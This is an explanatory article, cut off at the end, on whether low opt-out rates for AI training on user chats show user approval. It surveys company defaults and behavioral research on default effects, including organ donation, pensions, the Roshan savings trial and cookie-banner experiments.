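# Can opt-out rates tell AI developers what users want about training on their data?

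## What is an opt-out rate for AI training?

An opt-out rate for AI training is the share of a service's eligible users who have told the company not to train its AI models on their data. Most consumer AI services train on what people write unless the user switches this off, so the rate is the closest thing a company has to a user vote on the practice. Even if the rate is low, the company can't assume that the remaining users agree, because people leave settings alone for very different reasons.

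### Why developers want conversations and posts

Microsoft's privacy FAQ for its Copilot assistant describes training as providing a model with information that helps it learn to make predictions or decisions. The model behind a chatbot is a large language model, a program that learns the patterns of language by predicting text. Developers can use conversations to train it in several ways. They can add the text to the material the model learns from. Human reviewers can also read an exchange, mark a poor answer and suggest a better one, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Enough thumbs-up ratings together can also show the developer which answers people liked.

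Microsoft adds that its models learn general relationships in language and do not memorize specific conversations. That is the intention, but models sometimes reproduce passages they were trained on. In *Position*, a survey of privacy risks in language models, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) count this among the ways personal data can leak, but argue that researchers have paid it too much attention compared with other risks.

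Developers have a practical reason to want this material. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI companies admit they have already scraped as much English-language text from the web as they can, and now pay publishers for more. Their own customers write new text every day. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that conversations expose its models to real-world problems. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) says the company wants to capture dialects, local knowledge and the way different countries use humor and sarcasm, which is why it wants public posts as well as chats. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group with no stake in promoting these companies, agrees in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that a tool generally gets more accurate and useful the more information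 it trains on.

The benefit is real, and much of it comes from variety. A setting that is on by default provides that variety without anyone having to volunteer.

### Opt-out, opt-in and active choice

A default is the outcome a person gets by doing nothing. Under an opt-out design, the developer trains on a person's data unless that person switches training off, while under an opt-in design it does so only if the person switches training on. An active choice has no default, because the person must answer yes or no before continuing.

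Companies tend to describe all of these designs as giving users "control" or "a choice". That is true in a sense, because a determined user can get either outcome under each design, but the designs differ in what happens to less determined users.

### What the main services do

King and colleagues read 28 policy documents from six American developers and found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. (They found nothing about this in Amazon's written policies and relied on a notice in its chat window.) *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026), a Scripps News report from late September, described the same default at most major chatbots. In a May 2026 count, the security firm Surfshark found that eight of the ten most popular social media platforms also had AI training switched on by default, according to PPC Land's *Meta drops Instagram AI tagging tool*.

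The details come mostly from the companies' help pages, including OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and an FAQ from xAI (2025), the developer of Grok. The table covers personal accounts only.

| Service | Starting position | How a user stops it | What the company may still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | On for Free, Plus and Pro | A toggle, a request through the privacy portal, or a temporary chat | Rated conversations; some sessions in a program for sensitive security work |
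| Claude (Anthropic) | On, but shown on a screen that users must pass | A toggle, or an incognito chat | Rated conversations; chats flagged for safety review |
| Gemini (Google) | On for adults | Turning off "Keep activity", or a temporary chat | Chats attached to feedback; anonymized data made from chats |
| Meta AI (Meta) | On, for public posts as well as chats | An objection form in the EU; no clear route in the US | Messages that someone else in a chat shares with the AI |
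| Copilot (Microsoft) | On in most countries | Separate toggles for text and voice | Conversations, for other product improvement and for advertising |
| Grok (xAI) | On | A toggle, or a private chat | Feedback; signed-out chats in some regions |

The adult default listed for Gemini comes from an earlier version of Google's notice, from March 2025, under which users below 18 had to turn the setting on. Google uses typed chats and transcripts for training while "Keep activity" is on, but it uses recordings of a user's voice and live video only if the user separately allows it. Gemini therefore has both an opt-out and an opt-in design.

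Meta is the exception. In Europe, it sends users notices with a link to an objection form. For the United States, King and colleagues found no clear opt-out route in Meta's policies, and Briceño (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that Meta's AI tool gave users no way to opt out. Where users cannot opt out, there is no opt-out rate, and a count of zero objections would not show whether they accept training on their data.

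### Anthropic's change in 2025

Claude is the service in the table that changed sides. Until September 2025 Anthropic trained on a consumer's chats only if that person had explicitly opted in. On August 28, 2025 it announced the new arrangement in Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Existing users would see a pop-up window containing the new terms and the training setting, and after October 8 they would have to make a selection in order to keep using Claude. (The deadline seems to have slipped: a law firm's client note from mid-September, Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), gives September 28.)

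Anthropic presented this change as "giving users the choice". Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025).

The screen is an opt-out design in the terms used here, though an unusually visible one. People have to respond to it, as they would with an active choice, but Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* reports that the training option is already switched on for new users. A person who clicks straight through therefore ends up with training enabled.

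The setting's visibility matters for interpreting the rate, because everyone who passed that screen had at least a chance to notice it. Nobody could assume that about a toggle three menus deep. But a count of settings could not separate the people who read the screen and agreed from the people who wanted to get back to work. The choice also affected how long chats were stored. Anthropic keeps the chats of users who allow training for five years, against 30 days for those who refuse, so some users might have switched training off only to avoid the longer storage.

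### Business customers start from the other side

The same companies mostly reverse the default for organizations. OpenAI does not train on data from its business products unless the customer opts in. Anthropic's 2025 change exempted Claude for Work, its government and education products, and access through its API (the interface other software uses to call the model). Microsoft does not train on data from people who sign in to Copilot with a work account, nor does xAI train on data from its business customers.

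King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system in which paying customers get privacy by default. But ChatGPT Plus and Claude Max subscribers also pay, and they start with training on, as free users do. Business customers differ from these subscribers in having a negotiated contract, and often a legal department to review it.

When the customer is a company, these developers do not take a failure to object as permission to train on its data. This does not show that consumers would also refuse if they had lawyers, because companies have trade secrets and duties to their clients that most consumers do not.

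### Who counts as having opted out

The rate is a fraction:

opt-out rate = eligible users who have switched training off or lodged an objection ÷ all eligible users

Deciding whom to count in the numerator and denominator takes a lot of judgment. The numerator clearly includes people who turn off the ChatGPT toggle or use OpenAI's privacy portal, provided the company counts anyone who did both only once. It is harder to place a user who leaves the toggle on but opens a temporary chat for anything personal. That user has refused training on the conversations that mattered to them, but an account-level count would record no objection. It would also miss people who follow the advice of Google, Microsoft and xAI not to type in anything sensitive. Someone who deletes their account in protest disappears from both the numerator and the denominator, so even the strongest objection can leave the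 rate almost unchanged.

An opt-out rate can also count people who don't object to training. Turning off "Keep activity" in Gemini stops training and keeps future chats out of the user's history, so some users may turn it off only to hide their chats from people who share their computer. Others who dislike training may leave it on because turning it off disconnects Gemini from Google Workspace, the suite that includes Gmail and Docs. Because the same setting controls training, chat history and the Workspace connection, a user's choice doesn't show which of these they cared about.

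The opt-out rate also depends on the denominator. A service might have 100 million accounts, 40 million of them active in the past month, and 20 million people who opened a notice about training. If 2 million of the people who opened the notice switch training off, the opt-out rate is 2% of accounts, 5% of active users or 10% of those who opened the notice. All three figures are correct, so a company that wanted to look popular could publish the lowest.

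An opt-out rate also depends on which users are eligible for training. As of late 2025, Microsoft did not train on data from Copilot users who were signed out, were under 18, or lived in Brazil, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea, Vietnam or mainland China. Including them in the denominator would count them as users who chose not to opt out, when they had nothing to opt out of. Signed-out use also complicates the count for ChatGPT. OpenAI saves a signed-out user's choice in the browser, so one person with a laptop and a phone could be counted as two users with opposite preferences.

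### What an opt-out leaves out

Even a well-defined opt-out rate measures only how many users have turned off a setting, and that setting covers less than its name suggests. The clearest exception is feedback. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out later rates an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. With Gemini, feedback can include the last 24 hours of chats. Mireshghallah and Li regard this as a way of getting around people's privacy choices. The companies disclose the practice, and sending feedback is voluntary, but rating an answer is poor evidence that someone has reconsidered a decision about training.

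Some products also have their own opt-out settings. OpenAI has one for voice and another for the wider working environment of Codex, its coding tool. The main ChatGPT toggle does not change the Codex setting, so a programmer could wrongly believe they had opted out of everything.

Opting out also has a limited effect on past data. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, after a user switches training off, the company leaves stored chats out of future training runs, but the data stays in models it has already trained and in runs already under way. OpenAI and xAI promise only to keep new conversations out of training. In its late-2025 FAQ, Microsoft promised to exclude past, present and future conversations, but its support page from August 2026 mentions only future ones. Opt-out rates measured a year apart at the same service might therefore reflect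 different decisions.

People also appear in data that others supply. Meta does not train on private messages unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI, but that person may not be the one who wrote them. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, also at Open Terms Archive, notes that Facebook's revised policy covers information that others give Meta's AI about a user. A user's own account settings do not record an objection to what a friend pastes into a chatbot.

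### The missing numbers

Searches as of early December 2026 found no published opt-out rate for AI training from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or xAI. The companies presumably know their rates, since they have to honor each user's setting. Newton-Rex (2024) observed in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, an essay against opt-out schemes for creative work, that companies that run opt-outs generally do not share the numbers.

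Newton-Rex gives one exception, the music library AudioSparx, where 10% of members opted out of a training deal with the AI company Stability AI. That figure has a fairly clear denominator, but it concerns musicians deciding about their recordings, and applying it to people's conversations with a chatbot would be rash.

Amazon supplied another figure in March 2025, when it withdrew a setting that stopped some Echo speakers from sending voice recordings to its cloud. Amazon said that less than 0.03% of customers used the setting, SecurityWeek reported. But it worked on only three Echo models, and only for customers in the United States with the device set to English, so Amazon's "customers" may well have included many people who could not have used it. The setting also governed where Amazon processed recordings, not whether it trained on them. The figure is therefore close to useless as a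 measure of what people want, but it is a good example of a company citing a tiny percentage when it removes an option.

### Four readings of a low rate

Suppose a company did publish a careful figure, and it was 5%. There are four ways to read the other 95%.

Some users who don't opt out may know about the setting and want the company to train on their data, perhaps because they expect better models in return. Others may know about it and not mind whether it is on or off. Many may not know that the setting exists, or may misunderstand what it does. Newton-Rex favors this explanation for creators, citing reports that many instructors on the course platform Udemy heard about an AI opt-out only after the window had closed. Finally, some users may object, but not strongly enough to go through the menus or to give up a feature, like the Gemini user who would lose the connection to Workspace.

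In any real population, the 95% who don't opt out will be a mixture of users who are unaware of the setting, deterred from using it, indifferent, or in favor of training. The opt-out rate doesn't measure the size of each group, but what the company should conclude depends on those sizes. If most of these users are unaware, a clear notice should raise the rate. If most are deterred by the effort or by losing other features, a shorter process or a setting that controls only training should raise it. Indifferent users would keep whichever default they were given, so the company would lose their data if it switched to opt-in, even though they hadn't refused. Only users who approve of training would take the trouble to turn it on.

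## Why do people keep a default setting?

People keep default settings for at least six reasons besides liking them. They find switching takes effort, haven't noticed they have a choice, keep putting it off, take the default as a recommendation, dislike giving up what they already have, or don't care either way. Only the last reason is indifference, and several of the others can apply to people who object to the default.

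Together, these causes produce the default effect, which researchers measure as how much making an option the default changes the share of people who choose it. The effect is often large enough to turn a minority into a majority. Finding out which cause produced it is much harder than measuring it.

### Six reasons for staying put

Friction is the time, effort and clicks needed to change a setting. It stops people whose objection isn't worth the trouble to them.

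Salience is how likely a person is to notice that a choice exists and what it concerns. Low salience affects both people who have never heard of a setting and people who once knew about it but haven't thought of it since.

Some people intend to switch but keep the default because they procrastinate. Changing a setting takes a few minutes now and the benefit comes later, so each day it seems better to do it tomorrow.

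Some people read the default as advice. If they aren't sure what to choose, they may assume that whoever picked the default knew what suits most people.

Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more sharply than an equal gain, can lead the same person to keep either default. A user who starts with training on may dwell on the better models they would give up by switching it off, but if training had started off, they would dwell on the privacy they would lose by switching it on.

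Finally, some people are indifferent between the options.

These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when somebody redesigns the choice:

| Reason for staying | If switching gets easier | If the notice gets clearer | If the stakes get higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | More people switch | Little change, unless the notice includes the switch | More people switch |
| Low salience | Little change | More people switch | Little change until people hear about the stakes |
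| Procrastination | More people switch, especially if they can do it on the spot | Little change from a reminder, more from a deadline | Some people switch, but others still put it off |
| Default read as advice | Little change | More people switch if they learn that the default serves the company | More people look for advice elsewhere |
| Loss aversion | Little change | Little change | Little change if gains and losses grow together |
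| Indifference | Little change | Little change | More people switch, because they now have a reason to care |

People who approve of the default would keep it even if switching got easier or the notice got clearer, but so would people who are indifferent or loss-averse. If the opt-out rate doesn't change after these improvements, any of these reasons could explain it.

### Organ donation and the missing default

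The most famous evidence comes from organ donation. In 2003 the behavioral scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published an online experiment in which 161 people imagined that they had just moved to a new state. One group learned that residents there were not donors by default, and could confirm or change that status. A second group learned that residents were donors by default, and a third had to choose without a default.

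In the opt-in group, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% in the opt-out group. Effort can't explain much of the gap, because changing the answer took one mouse click. Failure to notice the question can't explain much of it either, since everyone had the question in front of them.

In the group that had to choose without a default, support was 79%. For this question, the opt-out result roughly matched that figure, while the opt-in design understated support by 37 percentage points. This is weak evidence of a close match, because if the three groups were about equal in size, each had only about 54 people, and the experiment could easily have missed a ten-point difference. The choice was also hypothetical.

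Opt-out designs do not always reveal what people want. In a 1993 Gallup poll, 85% of Americans approved of organ donation, so a default of donating matched most people's views. If most people would refuse AI training when asked directly, an opt-in design would match their views better. The experiment shows that a default can hide a preference, but somebody has to ask the question without a default to find out which default hides it.

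Replacing the default with a required choice doesn't always reveal a preference either, because some people haven't formed one. When Virginia required people to make a choice about organ donation, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided.

Johnson and Goldstein also compared consent to organ donation across European countries. In four opt-in countries, between 4% (Denmark) and 28% (the Netherlands) of people counted as consenting. In seven opt-out countries, between 86% (Sweden) and 99.98% (Austria) did. The Netherlands had sent more than 12 million letters to a population of 15.8 million to raise its consent rate, but the rate had not changed. Ignorance alone doesn't explain that result well, although many people may not have read the letters.

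The Austrian figure in this comparison counts everyone who had not filed an objection, whether or not they had ever thought about donating. Many people have since misread the comparison. Collins's *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?* quotes the behavioral scientist Dan Ariely describing the chart as the percentage of people "who are willing to donate their organs". Austria's opt-out rate was 0.02%, and reading that as 99.98% support is the same inference an AI company would make if it treated a low opt-out rate as approval of training.

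The effect on actual donation was far smaller. Using data from 1991 to 2001 and adjusting for factors such as religion, education and transplant infrastructure, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out default raised donations from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, or about 16%. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), treats presumed consent as one factor among many. One plausible reason for the gap is that families can still object and doctors may hesitate to rely on a default, because they don't take a missing objection as a firm wish.

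### Pensions and the default as advice

In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied employees at a company that had begun to enroll new employees automatically in its 401(k), the standard American workplace retirement account. Employees hired before the change had to sign up, while those hired after it were enrolled unless they opted out.

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, estimate that enrolling people in a pension by default made them 50% more likely to take part. But participation alone doesn't show why people stayed. They may have wanted a pension all along and hated paperwork.

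The employees' contribution and investment choices are more revealing. Automatic enrollment came with a default contribution rate and a default investment fund, and a substantial fraction of the new participants kept both. Few of the employees hired earlier had picked that combination when they had to choose for themselves. Unless the company had started hiring people with quite different preferences, the default must have caused much of the change.

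Madrian and Shea attributed this to inertia and to employees taking the default as investment advice. Unlike someone who keeps the default through inertia, someone who follows advice has made a decision of sorts, by trusting the employer to know better. That may be sensible if choosing a fund is hard and the employer has no reason to mislead.

This trust depends on who sets the default. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had designed the choice. Unlike an employer choosing a pension contribution, an AI developer that wants users' conversations benefits directly when people keep the default. Users who know this might give the default less weight as advice, while others might keep it because they assume the company chose it for their benefit. Their choice would then reflect their trust in the company rather than their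 view of training.

### Separating the causes in Afghanistan

Most studies compare defaults without changing the incentives around them. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, randomized both the default and the incentives. They worked with Roshan, then Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator, on a new savings account that took contributions directly from employees' pay.

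They gave each of 949 employees a default contribution of either 5% of salary or nothing. Separately, they assigned each person an employer match of 0%, 25% or 50% on whatever they saved. Employees could set their own rate anywhere from 0% to 10%, and could withdraw their contributions at any time, although an early withdrawal meant losing the match. After two months, this is how many were contributing:

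| Employer match | Default of 0% | Default of 5% | Default effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 48% | 47 points |
| 25% | 27% | 71% | 44 points |
| 50% | 57% | 86% | 29 points |

Across all the groups, the default raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as a 50% match did. Without the default, Roshan would have had to contribute half as much as employees saved to get a similar number to take part.

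The table also shows that the default effect shrank when a generous match raised the stakes, as we would expect from either friction or indifference, but it didn't disappear. Even with a 50% match, about four in ten employees with a zero default saved nothing. Some of them may have had no money to spare, but that can't account for the whole difference between the groups, because random assignment should have spread hardship evenly across them.

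The researchers then tried to rule out causes one by one. They assigned the defaults by lottery and told everyone so, which left little reason to read a default as advice. Only 6 of 472 employees actively chose the 5% rate that the company had used as a default. Most people who opted in chose the 10% maximum.

To make switching easy, the company let employees change their rate by telling human resources in person, by phone, by email or by text. In a survey, 87% reported fully understanding the product and more than 70% knew they could switch by calling human resources. This is good evidence that paperwork wasn't the main obstacle, but a sizable minority may not have known they could call.

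Reminders had little effect on employees at Roshan. The researchers texted some employees their current contribution and the number to call to change it, and 6 of 224 switched. Phone surveys about the account prompted 3 of 441 to switch. By then the employees had sat through an hour of training and received a message every payday, so the reminders told them little that was new. Chatbot users get nothing like that preparation, so the weak effect at Roshan doesn't show that a clear notice about AI training would have equally little effect.

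A financial consultation worked better. A representative phoned employees, offered to calculate how much they would save at different rates, and let them switch during the call. Of the 469 employees assigned to receive an offer, 54 (11.5%) switched, and 47 of those had asked for help with the calculations. Employees seem to have benefited from help in thinking through the decision, rather than from learning that there was one to make.

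Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that the effort of thinking, combined with procrastination, explains much of the default effect. Their model uses present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to whatever happens now. Suppose switching brings a later benefit *v* and costs effort *c*, and a person multiplies everything in the future by a factor *β* below 1. Then:

value of switching today = *βv* − *c*

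value of switching tomorrow = *βv* − *βc*

If *v* is 10, *c* is 5 and *β* is 0.7, switching today is worth 2 and switching tomorrow seems to be worth 3.5, so the person waits. The calculation is the same the next day, and someone who doesn't foresee this can put off forever a change they think worthwhile. One employee told the researchers that he had meant to change his rate in each of the previous six months but had never found time to think through his budget.

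To test this, they measured present bias with choices between real payments at different dates. The least present-biased tenth of employees were about 9 percentage points less likely to stay at the default than the most present-biased tenth. This is modest support for their explanation. In the simplest version of the analysis, present bias accounted for only about 1% of the variation in who stayed. Most people also kept their existing setting after the consultation.

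Some employees may have been content with the default. When the researchers asked people why they hadn't changed their contribution, common answers were that they couldn't save, didn't want to take part, or were satisfied with the default. People aren't always good at explaining their own inaction, but it would be odd to discount these answers and accept the ones about procrastination.

Blumenstock and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't rule out loss aversion. If employees had measured losses against their old take-home pay, those with a 5% default and no employer match should have switched to contributing nothing, but 36% kept contributing exactly 5%. However, employees may have started measuring losses against the new split between savings and spending as soon as they learned their assigned default.

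### When everyone had to answer

After six months Roshan removed the matches and asked each employee to decide whether to keep saving. Overall, 45% said yes. Among those who had started with a zero default and no match, 34% said yes, although only one of the 161 people in that group had opted in during the first two pay periods.

A company looking at that group's opt-in rate would have concluded that practically nobody wanted the account. A third of them did want it when somebody made them answer. (Some employees had left by then, and six months of surveys and reminders may have changed a few minds, so the two figures aren't a perfect before-and-after comparison.)

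The original default still mattered at this point. Employees who had started at 5% were 10 percentage points more likely to continue than those who had started at zero, even though both groups faced the same question. They were also more likely to say they could afford to save (71% versus 64%), apparently because some had learned from six months of saving that they could.

A default can give people experience of an option, and that experience can change what they want, so they may not have a true preference that is independent of the default. If AI users who have had training switched on for years are asked to choose now, their answers will reflect views that the old default may have helped to form. Those answers still matter, but they are different from the answers of new users.

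### Costs that people know about and still overlook

*Salience and Taxation* (Chetty, Looney and Kroft, 2009) studies sales tax, not defaults, but it is relevant here because it separates knowing about a cost from having it in mind when making a choice.

Most American shops leave sales tax off the price on the shelf and add it at the register. At one supermarket in Northern California, researchers put extra tags on about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants for three weeks, showing the price with the 7.375% tax included. The tags didn't change what anyone paid, but sales fell by about 8% compared with products without the new tags and with similar stores nearby.

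From this they could estimate how much of the tax shoppers had been responding to before. For these products, a 1% price rise reduced sales by about 1.59%. If shoppers had been ignoring the tax completely, revealing it should have cut sales by 1.59 × 7.375, or about 11.7%. On the simplest comparison, the actual fall was 7.6%:

share of the tax that shoppers responded to = 1 − 7.6 ÷ 11.7 ≈ 0.35

So a 10% sales tax affected demand about as much as a 3.5% price rise. The sudden appearance of 750 tags may itself have put off some customers, which would exaggerate the result.

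Chetty and colleagues checked this with beer sales across American states from 1970 to 2003. The posted price of beer includes excise tax but usually not sales tax. An excise increase that raised the price by 1% cut consumption by about 0.87%, but an equivalent sales tax increase cut it by at most 0.20%. Sales tax also applies to other goods, which makes switching away from beer less attractive, but adjusting for that raised the figure only to 0.33%. The difference persisted over three years, so people weren't merely slow to learn about new taxes.

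Shoppers knew about the tax but still shopped by the shelf price. When the researchers surveyed grocery shoppers, the median person correctly said, for seven out of eight products, whether sales tax applied.

If a survey found that most chatbot users know their conversations can become training data, that wouldn't show that they think about it when they open the app or considered it when they left a setting alone. A notice at the moment of choice could change the opt-out rate even if users already knew the information in it.

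### The average effect and its spread

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results comparing opt-in with opt-out designs, covering 73,675 people. They estimated an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised its uptake by an average of about 27 percentage points.

Results varied widely around the 27-point average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significant in the opposite direction. About 98% of the variation between results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Subtracting 27 points from an AI company's figures therefore would not show what its users prefer.

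Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and perhaps smaller ones on environmental choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that people have weaker preferences about what they buy. AI training doesn't clearly belong to either category, because it comes with a consumer product but some users may object to it on principle, as people do on environmental issues.

They also had two coders rate how far each study's design would make people see the default as advice, as the status quo, or as the easier option. Default effects were larger where the default looked like advice or the status quo. Ease made no detectable difference, which seems to count against friction as an explanation, but few of the studies varied the effort of switching very much, and real institutions do. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later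 required a notarized statement. Experiments in which everyone can switch with one click don't measure how much difference it makes to require a notary or bury a toggle in a menu.

The time available to decide also seems to matter. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which defaults had a larger effect when people had to decide quickly, and little or no effect when they took longer. Consent screens tend to appear when someone has opened an app to do something else, so two companies could show identical wording and get different opt-out rates because one interrupted its users in the middle of a task.

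### How much survives publication bias

Defaults are a kind of nudge, an intervention that changes how options appear without forbidding any of them or changing the incentives much. Nudge research has serious publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results are more likely to be published. An average of published studies can therefore show an effect where none exists.

The dispute became heated in 2022, after a meta-analysis of 447 nudge effects reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalyzed the data and found no evidence of an average effect after correcting for studies missing from the literature. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, have since extended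 the criticism to attempts to change climate-related behavior.

The statistics blog Data Colada argued that the 447 effects came from such different interventions that their mean, corrected or not, doesn't describe any of them. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues accepted that the variety among the studies was an important issue. According to PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging*, they had already written in their original letter that some nudges might work even where the evidence was against an average effect.

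Defaults are the nudges most likely to be an exception. Another group of critics also saw no reason to expect large and consistent effects from most nudges, but they explicitly exempted defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues had checked their own data for publication bias and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. Adding eight hypothetical missing studies raised their estimate of the default effect from 0.68 to 0.80. They warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much, so the higher figure deserves little weight.

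The individual field studies are more reassuring than any of these corrections. Blumenstock and colleagues registered their trial and found a 40-point difference (standard error 3 points) among more than 900 people whose own wages were at stake. Selective publication could make the typical default look stronger than it is, but it couldn't plausibly produce a difference that large if the true effect were zero. The criticism does mean that we can't be confident a new default in a new setting will have the average effect.

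### What this means for an opt-out rate

In the previous section's example, 5% of users opted out of training. The other 95% kept the default, and the causes above imply different things about what they want.

If users keep the default because opting out is a hassle, they dislike training on their data less than they dislike the trouble of switching it off. When opting out takes a single obvious button, the company can fairly say that the remaining objections are weak. But if users have to fill out a long form or lose a feature to opt out, they could object quite strongly and still keep the default.

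People who never noticed the setting might be horrified by it, so their inaction puts no upper limit on how strongly they would object. Procrastinators may already have decided to opt out, so counting them as supporters would reverse their view. People who read the default as advice have trusted the company, and might change their minds if they learned why it chose that setting. Loss-averse people who left training on would have left it off just as readily if that had been the default.

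Changing the design can only partly show why users keep the default. If the company moves the toggle to the front page and the opt-out rate stays at 5%, the other users may approve, be indifferent, or not have read the new page. Experiments on cookies and personal data have tested such changes, and economists have worked out which assumptions are needed to infer preferences from the results.

It is easier to interpret the choice of the 5% who opted out. They noticed the setting, formed some idea of what it did and made the effort to change it. A few may have wanted something else, such as hiding their chat history, but most of the causes in this section lead people to leave a setting alone, so they can't explain why these users changed it.

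## How much do defaults and design change privacy choices?

Small design changes can greatly affect privacy choices. In one field experiment, moving the "reject" button behind an extra click cut the share of people who rejected cookies by at least two-thirds. In another, a pre-selected "yes" lowered the price people asked for their Facebook data by about a fifth. But most people in the first experiment accepted cookies even when nothing in the design pushed them to, so a low opt-out rate doesn't always hide a majority who would rather refuse.

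### A browser extension that replaced cookie banners

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Sites use cookies to remember logins and preferences, and advertisers use them to track people across sites. With both cookie banners and AI training settings, the company that wants the data usually designs the screen where people refuse it.

For *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) recruited Americans through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Participants installed a Chrome extension called Cookie Manager, which showed them a consent banner when they first visited a site, replacing the site's own banner if it had one. If the site had a consent form, the extension passed the person's choice on to the site. The main analysis covers 563 people.

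Participants first visited 20 websites that the researchers had picked, ranging from Facebook and Amazon to sites few of them would have known. This let the researchers compare many people's choices on the same sites. Participants then browsed as usual for a week, while the extension showed a banner at most once every 10 minutes to some people and at most once an hour to others. That week showed how people chose when they had opened a page to do something else.

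For each person and each new site, the extension picked one of six designs at random. The neutral design had three buttons of the same color, which opened the cookie settings, accepted all cookies, or rejected all but the essential ones. One design removed "accept" from the first screen and another removed "reject", so people had to open the settings to find the missing button. Two others each moved one of these buttons to the top, and the last put "accept" on top and grayed out the other buttons. Every banner had an X in the corner that closed it.

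The table gives the results for natural browsing. It adds the estimated effect of each design to the shares for the neutral banner.

| Design | Accepted all | Rejected all | Closed the banner | Accepted some |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 61% | 14% | 22% | 3% |
| "Reject" hidden in settings | 66% | 5% | 24% | 5% |
| "Accept" hidden in settings | 18% | 23% | 52% | 7% |
| "Accept" on top | 65% | 14% | 18% | 4% |
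| "Reject" on top | 61% | 16% | 20% | 3% |
| "Accept" on top, others gray | 64% | 12% | 20% | 4% |

### One extra click

Hiding the "reject" option cut rejections by 9.4 percentage points in natural browsing, from 14% to about 5%, and by 17.8 points on the directed visits, from 24% to about 6%. These are large drops for a small amount of friction, since opening the settings took people only about four seconds longer.

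On the directed visits, full acceptance rose by 8.3 points, less than half the fall in rejections. The other people who gave up on rejecting closed the banner or allowed some cookies in the settings. A company that counted only the increase in acceptance would therefore underestimate how many refusals its design had prevented.

The effect was just as strong when the extension hid "accept" instead. Acceptance fell by about 70% in both parts of the study, and in natural browsing more than half of people closed the banner. Fewer than one person in five accepted all cookies with that design, compared with three in five with the neutral banner, so the results for that design alone would understate how many people were willing to accept.

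Button color and order had much smaller effects. Putting "accept" on top raised acceptance by 3.8 points in natural browsing, and graying out the other buttons had no detectable further effect. Putting "reject" on top raised rejections by 2 points. On the directed visits, when people were presumably paying more attention, order alone made no detectable difference.

Tripling an AI company's 5% opt-out rate to correct for a buried toggle would be a mistake, because everyone in the cookie experiment was shown a banner. Someone who has never opened a chatbot's settings faces the extra clicks and also doesn't know the toggle exists. The correction could be much larger than threefold, or much smaller if the people who care most have already found the toggle.

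Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, found that removing the opt-out button from the first page of a cookie notice raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, several times the increase that Farronato and colleagues found. They had only 40 participants, so the size of their effect is less certain. They also found that putting more detailed controls on the first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 points, and that showing the notice as a banner or a barrier made no difference.

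In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) concluded from a field study on a partner website that fewer than 0.1% of users would actively consent to third-party cookies if sites followed the principles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Under those principles, data protection would be the default, and users would consent to each purpose separately. Third-party cookies are placed in the browser by companies other than the site itself.

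Depending on the design, one could report that about 60% of people accept cookies or that fewer than one in a thousand do. The studies differ in their participants and in which cookies they covered, but the gap is so wide that we should be suspicious of any single consent rate reported without showing the screen people saw.

### What people thought closing the banner did

Closing the banner left the website's default in place, which for American sites normally means accepting all cookies. Yet 52.2% of participants thought closing it rejected cookies, and only 21.7% thought it accepted them. The rest were unsure or didn't answer.

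Averaged over all the designs, participants explicitly rejected cookies 16% of the time and closed the banner 26% of the time. Farronato and colleagues estimated that participants meant to reject cookies about 30% of the time, counting each closure as the choice the person believed it made. A company that counted only clicks on "reject" would have missed nearly half of the intended refusals.

These people took an action they thought was a refusal, and the website treated it as acceptance. They hadn't procrastinated, and most weren't indifferent. Someone who dismisses a chatbot's notice about training could make the same mistake, particularly if they have learned from cookie banners that the X means "no".

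People also closed banners more often as the week went on. This may be partly because they lost interest in the study, since showing banners every 10 minutes instead of every hour made no detectable difference to their choices. But people closed banners much more often while browsing naturally than on directed visits (22% against 8% for the neutral banner), so the default will probably decide more outcomes when a company interrupts people in the middle of a task.

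### Most people still accepted

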